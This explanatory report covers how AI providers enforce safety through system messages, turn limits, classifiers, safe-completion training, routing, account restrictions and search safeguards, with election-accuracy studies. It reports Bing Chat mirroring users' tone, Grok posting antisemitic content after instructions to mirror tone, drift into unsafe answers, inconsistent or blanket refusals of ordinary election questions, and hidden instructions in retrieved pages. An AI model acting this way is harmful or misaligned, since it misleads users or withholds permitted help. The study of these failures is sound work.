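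Larger models don't always follow the system message more closely. Among the Gemma 4 models, the effect of the system message grew with size. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) found the reverse for Qwen3-VL, which handles images as well as text. The score for keeping to the system message when the user contradicted it fell from 19.1 for the smallest model to 8.4 for the largest. The same test showed that rules can reduce accuracy even when models follow them. Adding a system message lowered accuracy on the underlying task by 30% to 70% in all 16 models, with Claude Opus 4.7 dropping from 83.1 to 52.4.

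### Long conversations and Bing's turn limits

Microsoft ran into a different problem within days of launching the new Bing in February 2023. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chat could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside Microsoft's "designed tone". New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that his conversation with it unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards, GeekWire reported.

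Microsoft gave two explanations, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The metaprompt was probably still in the input throughout, since Microsoft described it that April as being sent to the model with each new prompt. But by the fifteenth question, the model was continuing a text that contained far more conversation than instruction.

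Microsoft responded with a limit outside the model, announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. It capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Most people found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. The cap was reliable because ordinary software counted the turns, but it also ended long conversations that were going well, and many testers asked for longer chats to return. Digital Trends (2023) reported that by 8 March the limits were 10 turns per session and 120 per day. Microsoft said its internal testing would not typically have turned up very long sessions.

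In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) later measured this kind of drift. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and another to be joyful. At each round they substituted a test question to check whether the chatbot still followed its own instruction. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both drifted significantly within eight rounds, and Llama 2 also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction.

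A possible cause is the way models weight their input. To produce each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention. In a small Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped with each new turn but stayed nearly level within a single reply. Li and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since the two changes might have occurred together without one causing the other.

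Newer models still drift, but not always in a dangerous direction. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used system messages to assign fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to their usual manner, particularly when users asked for practical help. The conversations were well within the length each model can process, so the instructions had not dropped out of the input.

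At the start of the chat, the models playing characters answered more unsafe questions than the same models without a character. As the characters faded, the models refused more of these questions and ended up close to their normal behaviour. If this pattern holds generally, a metaprompt that repeats what the model learned in training loses little of its effect over a long chat. The rules most at risk are those that go beyond training, such as a children's service's limits that are much stricter than the model's own.

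The decline may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as a process that stays within bounds, and in *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), adherence under pressure changed little after the second turn. However, adherence could still level off too low to be reliable.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published antisemitic posts, including praise for Hitler. Four days later, xAI apologized and blamed a change to the software that supplied Grok's instructions. The change had been active for 16 hours, and xAI said it was independent of the underlying language model.

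xAI said the update had restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. xAI concluded that the instruction about tone in particular had led Grok to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread when it should have declined. Microsoft had described the same mirroring in Bing as an unwanted tendency of the model, but Grok had been instructed to do it.

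If xAI's explanation is right, a few sentences overcame much of the model's safety training across a public service in less than a day. Outsiders could not test this by running the system with and without those sentences, so they have to rely on xAI's account. Training a model to rank instructions by source would not have helped, and might have made things worse, because the harmful instructions came from the provider, whose instructions rank highest. An output classifier for hate speech could have stopped the posts because it would not have been following those instructions.

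### What to leave to the metaprompt

A metaprompt's main attractions are its sensitivity to context and the same speed that made Grok's instructions dangerous. Whether those advantages outweigh the lack of any guarantee depends on the possible harm. An occasional failure does little damage when the rule covers tone, language or citations, but even GPT-5.4's 98.3% is too low when the rule forbids instructions on making a weapon. At that rate, 100,000 requests that conflicted with the rule would produce about 1,700 answers that broke it. Microsoft calls safety system messages an incomplete solution and recommends combining them with content filters.

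An edit to the metaprompt affects every conversation at once, so Microsoft advises adding one part at a time and testing it with ordinary requests, borderline requests and deliberate attempts to get round it. It also advises choosing the version that best reduces the most severe failures, even if another version fails less often overall.

Testing a metaprompt on one model gives little indication of how it will work on another. Microsoft suggests different rules about disability for different models. The rules for GPT-5 ban the word "impairment", while those for the video model Sora 2 forbid visual clichés such as surrounding a person who has ADHD with sticky notes. Copilot can send a request to any of several models, so its metaprompt has to work on all of them, and Microsoft has to retest it whenever one changes.

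## What happens when something is flagged?

When a classifier flags something, the provider can block it or respond in other ways. The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe for the user.

| Response | What the user sees | Products known to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Another model answers | An ordinary answer, usually with no notice of the switch | ChatGPT |
| Partial or safer answer | General information without the dangerous details | ChatGPT |
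| Change of subject | A reply about something else | Bing |
| Ordinary web search | Links in place of a generated answer | Bing |
| Withheld output | No generated answer or picture | Bing |
| Crisis resources | A helpline number, and in Copilot the end of the exchange | Copilot, ChatGPT |
| Account restriction | Loss of a feature or the whole account, temporarily or permanently | Bing, Copilot, ChatGPT |
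| Report to authorities | Providers do not say whether they tell the user | Bing, Copilot, ChatGPT |

Image generators have further options, such as regenerating a picture or silently rewriting the request.

### Bing's three standard responses

Microsoft does not publish the wording that users see with any of Bing's three standard responses, or how often Bing uses each one.

Withholding the generated content is the surest way to keep harmful text from the user, but someone whose harmless request was flagged by mistake may not know whether to rephrase it or give up. Changing the subject keeps the conversation going. A joke about airports might be a reasonable substitute when the user asks for one about a nationality, but changing the subject would seem evasive in reply to a serious question about genocide.

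Sending the user to web search keeps the information available. A student looking for wartime propaganda can still find an archive, without the company's model summarizing the propaganda in its own words. This approach also suits subjects where the choice of source matters a great deal, such as elections. The linked pages can still be harmful, so this response does more to keep the company from producing harmful material than to keep the user from finding it.

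### How a flag could determine the response

Microsoft wrote in earlier reports only that flags may lead to mitigations, but in its report for the first half of 2026 it wrote that they lead to "tailored mitigations". The new wording implies that the response depends on the flag, but Microsoft does not explain how.

The category of the flagged content is a good starting point for choosing a response. When a prompt suggests self-harm, the person at risk is probably the user, so a helpline number is a sensible reply. It would be irrelevant to someone asking for malware.

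The system's response could then depend on the classifier's confidence. In the earlier example of a million prompts, the classifier raised 50 times as many false alarms at a threshold of 0.2 as at 0.9. A provider might answer more cautiously when a prompt scores above 0.2, because an overcautious answer does little damage, and withhold the answer only above 0.9. Even at 0.9, one flag in five was wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for withholding an answer but would be hard to defend for closing accounts, so a provider might require repeated flags or a human review first.

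OpenAI describes more of its process than Microsoft does. It explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then examine it in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, escalate the case or ban the user. OpenAI does not publish the scores that trigger a review or the detailed criteria reviewers apply.

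A user's history and apparent age can also affect the response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI said that if a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more conservative with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI was also working to apply those limits to anyone it predicted to be under 18, even without warning signs. Two people could therefore ask the same question and get different answers, with no way of knowing why.

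### Partial answers and safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend, so small changes in wording could decide the outcome. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same calculations about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how".

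Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is called safe-completion training. It concentrates on whether the answer is safe instead of on what the user intends. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response:

- a full answer, when the request is harmless;
- a general answer without working details, when the policy restricts the subject but does not forbid it;
- a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative, when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

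In the next stage, the model generates answers and receives a reward for each one. The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is the answer's helpfulness and *s* is its safety under the policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer therefore receives no reward, however helpful it is.

Suppose a user asks a question that could serve a chemistry student or a poisoner. With invented scores, complete instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview that explains the danger and suggests a safe experiment might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours the overview. Helpfulness includes support for the user's broader interests as well as the stated task, so a refusal can also earn a good reward if it includes an explanation and offers something useful.

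OpenAI changed the test in its policy on illegal activity from whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the policy would normally allow the information.

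The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's traffic and used a reasoning model to grade the answers. Two test models differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on harmless and openly malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may account for only part of the gain.

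The failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers who had not read OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grades. The safe-completion model's clearest advantage over the other test model was in helpfulness. Reviewers found its answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's answer more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the other model.

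A strict prompt classifier can cancel this benefit by blocking an ambiguous request before the model can give a partial answer. *ALTSTEER*, a research method from August 2026, keeps more of the traditional approach. It preserves the model's refusals but steers them toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Passing the conversation to another model

OpenAI can also change which model answers. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to manipulate.

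Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later described a broader trigger, "sensitive or emotional topics", according to The Decoder. The system can switch models for a single message, and users find out only if they ask. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that OpenAI did not make clear which topics count as sensitive. A mistaken switch is less disruptive than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, but someone who chose a model for its tone may notice the change.

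In May 2026 OpenAI extended this kind of caution across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. If someone says on Monday that they want to hurt a colleague and asks on Thursday about the colleague's commute, the summary can help ChatGPT connect the two.

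OpenAI reported that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. It did not give the rates before and after, so the number of remaining failures is unknown. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain errors. An incorrect summary could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to a user without the user ever learning why. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping the summaries for a limited time and using them only when a serious safety concern arises.

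### Suicide and self-harm

Copilot and ChatGPT handle signs of suicidal intent differently. When Copilot's classifiers detect language that may indicate an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, Microsoft says the system "disengages from the conversation" and shows crisis resources, such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. Microsoft does not say whether the user can continue the same chat afterwards.

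ChatGPT also provides local crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directs people to emergency help, but OpenAI trains it to continue the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a frightened user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply gives the 988 number and then adds, "Let's keep talking."

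Copilot's approach removes the risk that a model will give dangerous advice or encourage a suicidal person over a long exchange. But it ends the conversation just when the person has disclosed something painful, and some people may not call the number. ChatGPT's approach avoids this but depends on the model responding well every time.

OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users, or 1,500 per million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some flags will be false alarms. In ChatGPT, a false alarm may add an unnecessary helpline number to an answer, while in Copilot it could end a novelist's conversation about a character's death.

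OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In a separate automated test, 91% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians reviewing mental health conversations agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. These tests measure whether a reply matches what experts would want, not whether it helps the person who receives it.

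If a parent has linked their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, OpenAI may also notify the parent when its system and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. The parent receives only the information needed to support the teenager's safety and does not get access to the conversations.

### Warnings and account restrictions

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a graduated response to attempts to find child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and points the user to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online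 child sexual abuse* describes the aim as interrupting harmful behaviour and directing people to help.

Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI has also planned a way to end chats in which someone appears to fixate on violence.

Users who broke the rules of Copilot in Bing lost the advantages of signing in and had fewer turns per conversation. Microsoft imposed this penalty very rarely. In the first half of 2024, it reported restricting Copilot access temporarily in 68 cases and permanently in 20, with no appeals. From July to September 2024, it reported 24 temporary and 8 permanent restrictions.

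Restrictions on image generation were far more common. Restricted users lose access to Image Creator temporarily or permanently. Microsoft's *Bing Transparency Report* for January to June 2025 attributes all 8,253 restrictions in that period to attempts to bypass Image Creator's safety systems, and earlier reports give the same reason.

| Period | Image restrictions | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 (three months, includes the separate Designer service) | 45,412 | 15,296 |
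| January–June 2024 | 26,318 | 13,284 |
| July–December 2024 | 13,687 | 6,591 |
| January–June 2025 | 8,253 | 3,711 |
| July–December 2025 | no data | no data |
| January–June 2026 (images and video) | not given | 1,817 |

Restrictions fell by 69% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, while Bing's average monthly users in the EU stayed at about 132 million. Fewer people may have tried to get around the filters, or Microsoft may have become more lenient or worse at detecting such attempts. The products covered by the count also changed. Microsoft does not explain the drop, so the drop is not evidence that Image Creator became safer.

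The counts of 6,591 appeals and 13,687 restrictions don't show what share of restrictions were disputed or wrong. In the reports for 2024 and 2025, the appeal counts are worldwide, but the reports don't say whether the restriction counts are too. One person may have appealed the same suspension several times, while some people with a good case probably never appealed. The reports also omit how many appeals succeeded.

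The 2026 figure of 1,817 also includes appeals about video, and the report doesn't give the number of restrictions for comparison. It lists 2 appeals about image uploads separately.

### Reports to the authorities

The strength of the evidence matters most when a provider reports someone. When a user uploads a picture to Bing's visual search or its image or video creator, Bing calculates a hash, a short digital signature, and compares it with the hashes of known child abuse images. Microsoft's analysts check images associated with the hashes that child-protection organizations supply. If the upload matches, Bing blocks it and sends the available information to law enforcement. In the first half of 2025, Bing blocked 152,961 suspected items in its visual search. These came from ordinary image search, so they are weak evidence of how often people tried to misuse Image Creator.

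Hash matching can't detect new images, so finding them requires a classifier, which is less certain. fal, which tested OpenAI's new classifier for abuse images, reported that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another company, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

US law requires companies to report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that runs a national reporting system. OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

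Threats of violence require more judgement. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. Rijo reported that it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many led to an arrest or proved groundless.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account, and human reviewers banned its owner but did not contact the police. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had not found the credible and imminent planning it required before contacting them. Police alleged that about eight months after the ban, the owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

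In March 2026 a man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reviewed the conversation and reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. He had named a target, a method and a deadline, so the case was unusually clear. In April 2026 OpenAI described its criteria as flexible, because a dangerous user may not mention all of those details. Greater flexibility could catch more planned attacks but could also send the police to more people who were venting or writing fiction.

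### Do the responses help?

Users strongly prefer a partial answer to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot responses each. Each question came with a harmless or malicious reason for asking it, such as wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or wanting them to adapt into something offensive. The chatbot gave a full answer, a partial answer, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal with an offer of related information, or a plain refusal.

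People rated full answers highest, even when playing a malicious role, which shows why satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. Partial answers came next. Compared with full answers, they lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as plain refusals did. Refusals that offered related information, which resemble Bing's change of subject, ranked between partial answers and plain refusals. The assigned motive barely affected the ratings.

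The nine language models in the study seldom gave partial answers, which may be partly due to their training. Developers often train language models with reward models, which score the language models' answers, and the reward models that the researchers tested often ranked partial answers last.

The study's partial answers were deliberately vague and did not indicate that anything had been left out, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5 stated in its answer to the pyrotechnics question that it could not give the details. Participants may have liked the vague answers partly because they didn't feel like refusals. Users who don't realize that something is missing might also rely on an incomplete answer, which the study did not test.

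The participants played assigned roles in single exchanges, and the researchers could not check how well they stayed in role. Their ratings measure how a response feels to someone with little at stake, not whether a person with a real plan to hurt someone gives up after a partial answer or whether a suicidal person calls the helpline.

Researchers can study behaviour directly in ordinary search. In 2024 the University of Tasmania evaluated warnings and a chatbot that appeared after people made harmful searches. Unlike role-play, records from a live service can show whether people repeat the search or follow a link to support, but not whether someone who stops has changed their mind or moved to another site. The results may not apply to AI assistants, because someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for an hour could react to a warning quite differently from someone who has just typed a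 search.

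## What is different when the model searches the web?

A plain chatbot generates its answer from the prompt and what it learned in training. An AI search product also writes search queries, retrieves web pages and summarizes them, so other people's errors and lies can end up in its answers. Suppose a voter asks, "Can I still register to vote?" The model searches for the registration deadline, retrieves a page about the previous election and gives the wrong date. The question was harmless and the page was accurate when written, but the voter may miss the real deadline.

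### Four places where harm can enter

| Stage | What can go wrong | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| User's query or prompt | The user asks for harmful material or may be in danger | Query and prompt classifiers, public-service messages |
| Model's search query | It omits a detail, such as the year, or adds a loaded word | Possibly query classifiers |
| Retrieved pages | They are false, hateful, explicit or out of date | Removal from the index, SafeSearch, ranking by source quality |
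| Summary | It repeats a bad page or misreports a good one | Grounding instruction, output classifiers, links to sources |

Google checks the user's query before it generates an AI Overview, the summary that can appear with ordinary search results. According to Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), the company uses safety classifiers to look for queries that may be requests for hate speech, sexually explicit content, violent content or content about people who are not public figures. Private individuals need more protection in search than in a chatbot that doesn't search the web. A model has probably learned little about them, but a search can bring together an address, an employer and a photograph from three pages.

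When the model searches the web, it may write its own search query. Bing's classifiers cover search queries as well as prompts and responses, but it is unclear from Microsoft's description whether that includes queries written by the model. Even if it does, a classifier would probably pass most poorly written queries, because a query like "voter registration deadline" lacks a year but contains nothing harmful.

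Ranking is the main check on retrieved pages. Microsoft says relevance generally counts most in Bing's ranking, followed by quality and credibility. The quality score reflects a site's reputation, whether it resorts to abuse, how clearly it separates fact from opinion and how open it is about where its material comes from. Microsoft (2025) wrote in its September report under the EU's code of practice on disinformation that the same ranking applies to Bing's generative features. Google also uses its ordinary ranking to choose pages for AI Overviews.

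A search engine can only rank pages that exist. When a rumour is new or a subject is obscure, there may be few reliable pages about it, a gap known as a data void. People who want to spread a false story can publish before any journalist has looked into it, and their page may be the best match for an innocent question. Microsoft adjusts Bing's ranking when it finds someone exploiting a data void, and it also imports fact-checkers' verdicts, but both remedies depend on someone noticing the false story first.

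A provider can also exclude some sources. *Searching for Moderation*, by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, found in 2024 that ChatGPT Search summarized and linked to Russian state media that the EU and the United States had banned. It also sometimes credited those outlets with reporting from elsewhere. Bing and Google had safeguards against such links.

Retrieved pages may also contain hidden instructions that can change the answer if the model follows them.

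At the last stage, the grounding instruction tells the model to keep to the retrieved text. Google describes AI Overviews as "tightly grounded" in high-quality pages and says that invented content is very rare, but gives no rate. Grounding helps prevent invention, but a faithful summary of a false page is still false. Users can check the summary by following the links beside it, but those who want a quick answer have little reason to do so.

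### SafeSearch and public-service messages

SafeSearch is a setting that controls how much explicit material appears in search results. In Microsoft's *Keeping Trusted Content Visible in an AI-Powered Search World*, published in May 2026, the company describes three modes for Bing:

- Strict blocks explicit text, images and videos.
- Moderate filters and blurs explicit pictures and videos but leaves text alone. It is the default in most countries.
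- Off allows everything that local law permits.

Bing switches to Strict when it identifies a user as under 18, when the user has a parent-managed child account, or when local law requires more protection for minors. A child using a parent's computer may therefore get the adult default. Google tries to reduce this problem by estimating age from signs such as the kinds of videos a person watches, even if that person has not signed in. It also adds warnings to AI Overviews for users under 18.

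SafeSearch's Strict setting filters explicit material but not other harmful content, such as a page with the wrong registration deadline. Microsoft's post describes SafeSearch as a control on what users find in their results, and does not explain how the setting affects the pages that a model receives for a summary.

When a query suggests that someone may need help or may be looking for something illegal, Bing can add a public-service message at the top of the results, with guidance and links to verified helplines, adapted to the country. The topics include self-harm, domestic abuse, eating disorders and medical emergencies. Microsoft recently added messages for people whose intimate pictures have been shared without consent, telling them where to report it.

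There is some evidence that warning messages change behaviour. Google shows a prominent warning to people whose queries clearly relate to child sexual abuse material. In its own evaluations, the warning increased the share of searches after which the user clicked on nothing by 20% to 27%, and reduced further searches for such material by 15%. This is useful, but most of the further searches still took place, so Google also filters explicit results from these searches and removes known abuse material from its index.

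### Why a harm classifier passes a false answer

A classifier trained to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm would give "You can register until Friday" a score near zero in every category, whether the statement is true or false. A classifier can often recognize content that breaks the provider's policy from the words and their context, but whether a statement is true depends on facts outside the text, which may differ between counties and change from one election to the next.

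Software could compare each sentence of a summary with the retrieved pages and flag anything they don't support. This would catch an invented deadline but miss one copied from an outdated page. Checking whether the claims are true would require a reliable, current source for each one, and a provider with such a source could use it to write the answer.

Providers try to identify requests where false information is likely. Microsoft's September 2025 report describes flags in Copilot Search, Bing's AI summary feature, for prompts or outputs that "may result in low authority or misleading information". The system can then respond as it does to harmful content, for example by sending the user to traditional search. Microsoft does not explain what triggers these flags. It could be the subject of the prompt or low quality scores for the retrieved pages. Either would indicate a risk of error, but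 not whether a particular statement was wrong.

Google uses a classifier to improve results rather than block them. When it identifies a query as being about an election, Google's systems give more weight to information quality and can show election material from reliable third parties. An election query that the classifier misses gets ordinary results, and a query it flags by mistake may only get an unnecessary panel.

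### Sending the user back to the links

When a provider redirects someone to ordinary search, it stops summarizing but still lists pages. One reason is that people may trust a summary more than a link. Google gives this reason for applying stricter rules to features such as AI Overviews than to its web results. It bars hateful, harassing and violent content from those features, but removes relevant pages from web results only in limited cases, such as child abuse material, spam, highly personal information and valid legal complaints.

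A query can therefore produce no AI Overview but still return a link to a hateful page. In its 2025 assessment, Google found that some risk remained from harmful content in results for people looking for it, and judged this appropriate because broad restrictions would limit access to information. Bing also keeps misleading pages in its index but ranks them lower, and it will return less credible pages to a user who clearly wants them.

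How much redirection helps depends on the user. It protects people who did not want hateful material fairly well, because the ranking favours better pages, but anyone looking for that material loses only a summary and can still read the original. The voter might see the election office's page at the top of the list and get the right date, or might click on the same outdated page that misled the model. The number of answers a provider withholds is therefore a poor measure of the harm it prevents.

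In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that traditional search had never been perfectly useful or neutral either. A chatbot that answers one question in four wrongly could still do better than a list of search links, but only a direct comparison on the same questions can show whether it does.

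### Bing Chat in the elections of 2023

Elections are a good test of these safeguards because most of the questions are harmless and wrong answers can make people lose their vote. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) examined Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot, before the October 2023 Swiss federal election and state elections in Bavaria and Hesse.

The two organizations consulted political scientists and local journalists and wrote 3,515 prompts about voting, candidates, polls and party positions. From 21 August to 2 October, automated browsers with Swiss and German internet addresses asked Bing Chat questions. The browsers had no search history and used the chatbot's default mode. Microsoft's bot checks kept interrupting them, so the organizations could use only 867 of the prompts. They repeated those prompts to collect 5,759 question-and-answer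 pairs.

A third of the Bing Chat answers assessed contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated candidates and invented scandals. Bing Chat often attributed an error to a news outlet that had reported the subject correctly. In those cases it had summarized an accurate page incorrectly, so better search ranking would not have helped.

Bing Chat also gave evasive answers 40% of the time. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics accepted that declining to answer could be sensible when the model lacked good information, but they objected that Bing Chat did so inconsistently and often failed to answer simple questions about who was standing for election.

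The error rate stayed constant as the elections approached, even though more information was becoming available. The organizations reported some of the problems to Microsoft, which promised to address them, but a new sample a month later showed little change. Microsoft also recommended its more restricted "Precise" mode for sensitive subjects, but the default remained "Balanced", and most users had probably never changed it.

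### Refusals in 2024

Microsoft and Google made their chatbots decline election questions after further research by AI Forensics and a request for information from the European Commission. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024), by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, tested how consistently chatbots declined such questions. The team sent Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT closely related prompts that differed in details such as language, election and individual keywords. An academic version of the study by Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) covers ten languages and two elections, for the European Parliament and the US presidency.

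Gemini declined 98% of the prompts, and Copilot declined about half of the same sample. ChatGPT's website had no additional safeguard for elections. Copilot's refusals of questions about the European election also varied greatly by language.

| Language of the prompt | Share that Copilot declined |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Polish | 80% |
| Italian | 74% |
| French | 72% |
| German | 28% |
| Romanian, Swedish, Greek, Dutch | below 30% |

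A filter developed mainly on English examples might produce this pattern, but that would not explain why Polish did so much better than German, which far more people in the EU speak. The results also changed when the team asked equivalent questions in the same language about the US election, which suggests that the filter depended partly on particular words or names. Filters on other subjects also work better in some languages than in others.

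The percentages measure how often the chatbots declined to answer, not how often they were right. AI Forensics had counted evasive answers as a weakness of Bing Chat in 2023, but a year later it treated refusals as a sign that the safeguard was working. Both views are reasonable, because a refusal can keep a chatbot from giving a voter the wrong date but can also withhold the correct one. Whether it helps depends on how often the chatbot would have been wrong and where the voter looks next.

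Tests before three German state elections in September 2024 suggest that refusals can hide how inaccurate a chatbot's answers would be. AlgorithmWatch and the research company CASM Technology collected 107,021 answers to 512 prompts, Marsh reports in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*. Gemini was extremely effective at blocking election questions on its website. But AlgorithmWatch found that when Gemini was used through its API, which developers use to build it into their own products, 45% of its answers were inaccurate before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony, and 60% before the one in Brandenburg. OpenAI's GPT-4o was inaccurate about 14% of the time.

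Google's filter kept the errors from visitors to its website but did not make the model more accurate. Any company that used the API without adding its own filter could have passed those errors on to voters.

### Tests before the 2026 midterms

By 2026, chatbots were answering many more questions about elections. Before the US midterms that November, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The research firm Dewey Digital took questions word for word from Google's most popular search suggestions. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races.

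Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The error rate on these questions was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

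NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Gemini's website and API differed in a similar way in 2024. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website, and if so, missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

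The wording of a question also affected which pages were retrieved in the test. When questions repeated common attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets rose to 8.3%. A voter checking a rumour may therefore get an answer that draws more on partisan sources than the answer to a neutral question about the same candidate.

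The chatbots were less helpful in Spanish. From September, the researchers asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The chatbots refused to answer, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of the citations led to a page in Spanish. In 2024 Copilot had declined English questions most often, so a difference between languages can mean that one lacks a safeguard or that its speakers get fewer answers.

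Other tests from 2026 produced higher error rates, partly because they counted different things. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, analysed 2,400 answers to questions about voting in ten states, 400 from each of six models. ISD rated 29% of the answers to general questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and found that 12% could mislead. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error.

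The studies behind the 13.9% and Bing Chat's one in three differ in their questions, countries, products and definitions of an error, so the two figures do not show that errors have more than halved. States United's *AI and Elections*, based on 899 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search, did find that accuracy was improving, but that answers to common voter questions were still incomplete and inconsistent and that the two services did not consistently direct voters to authoritative sources.

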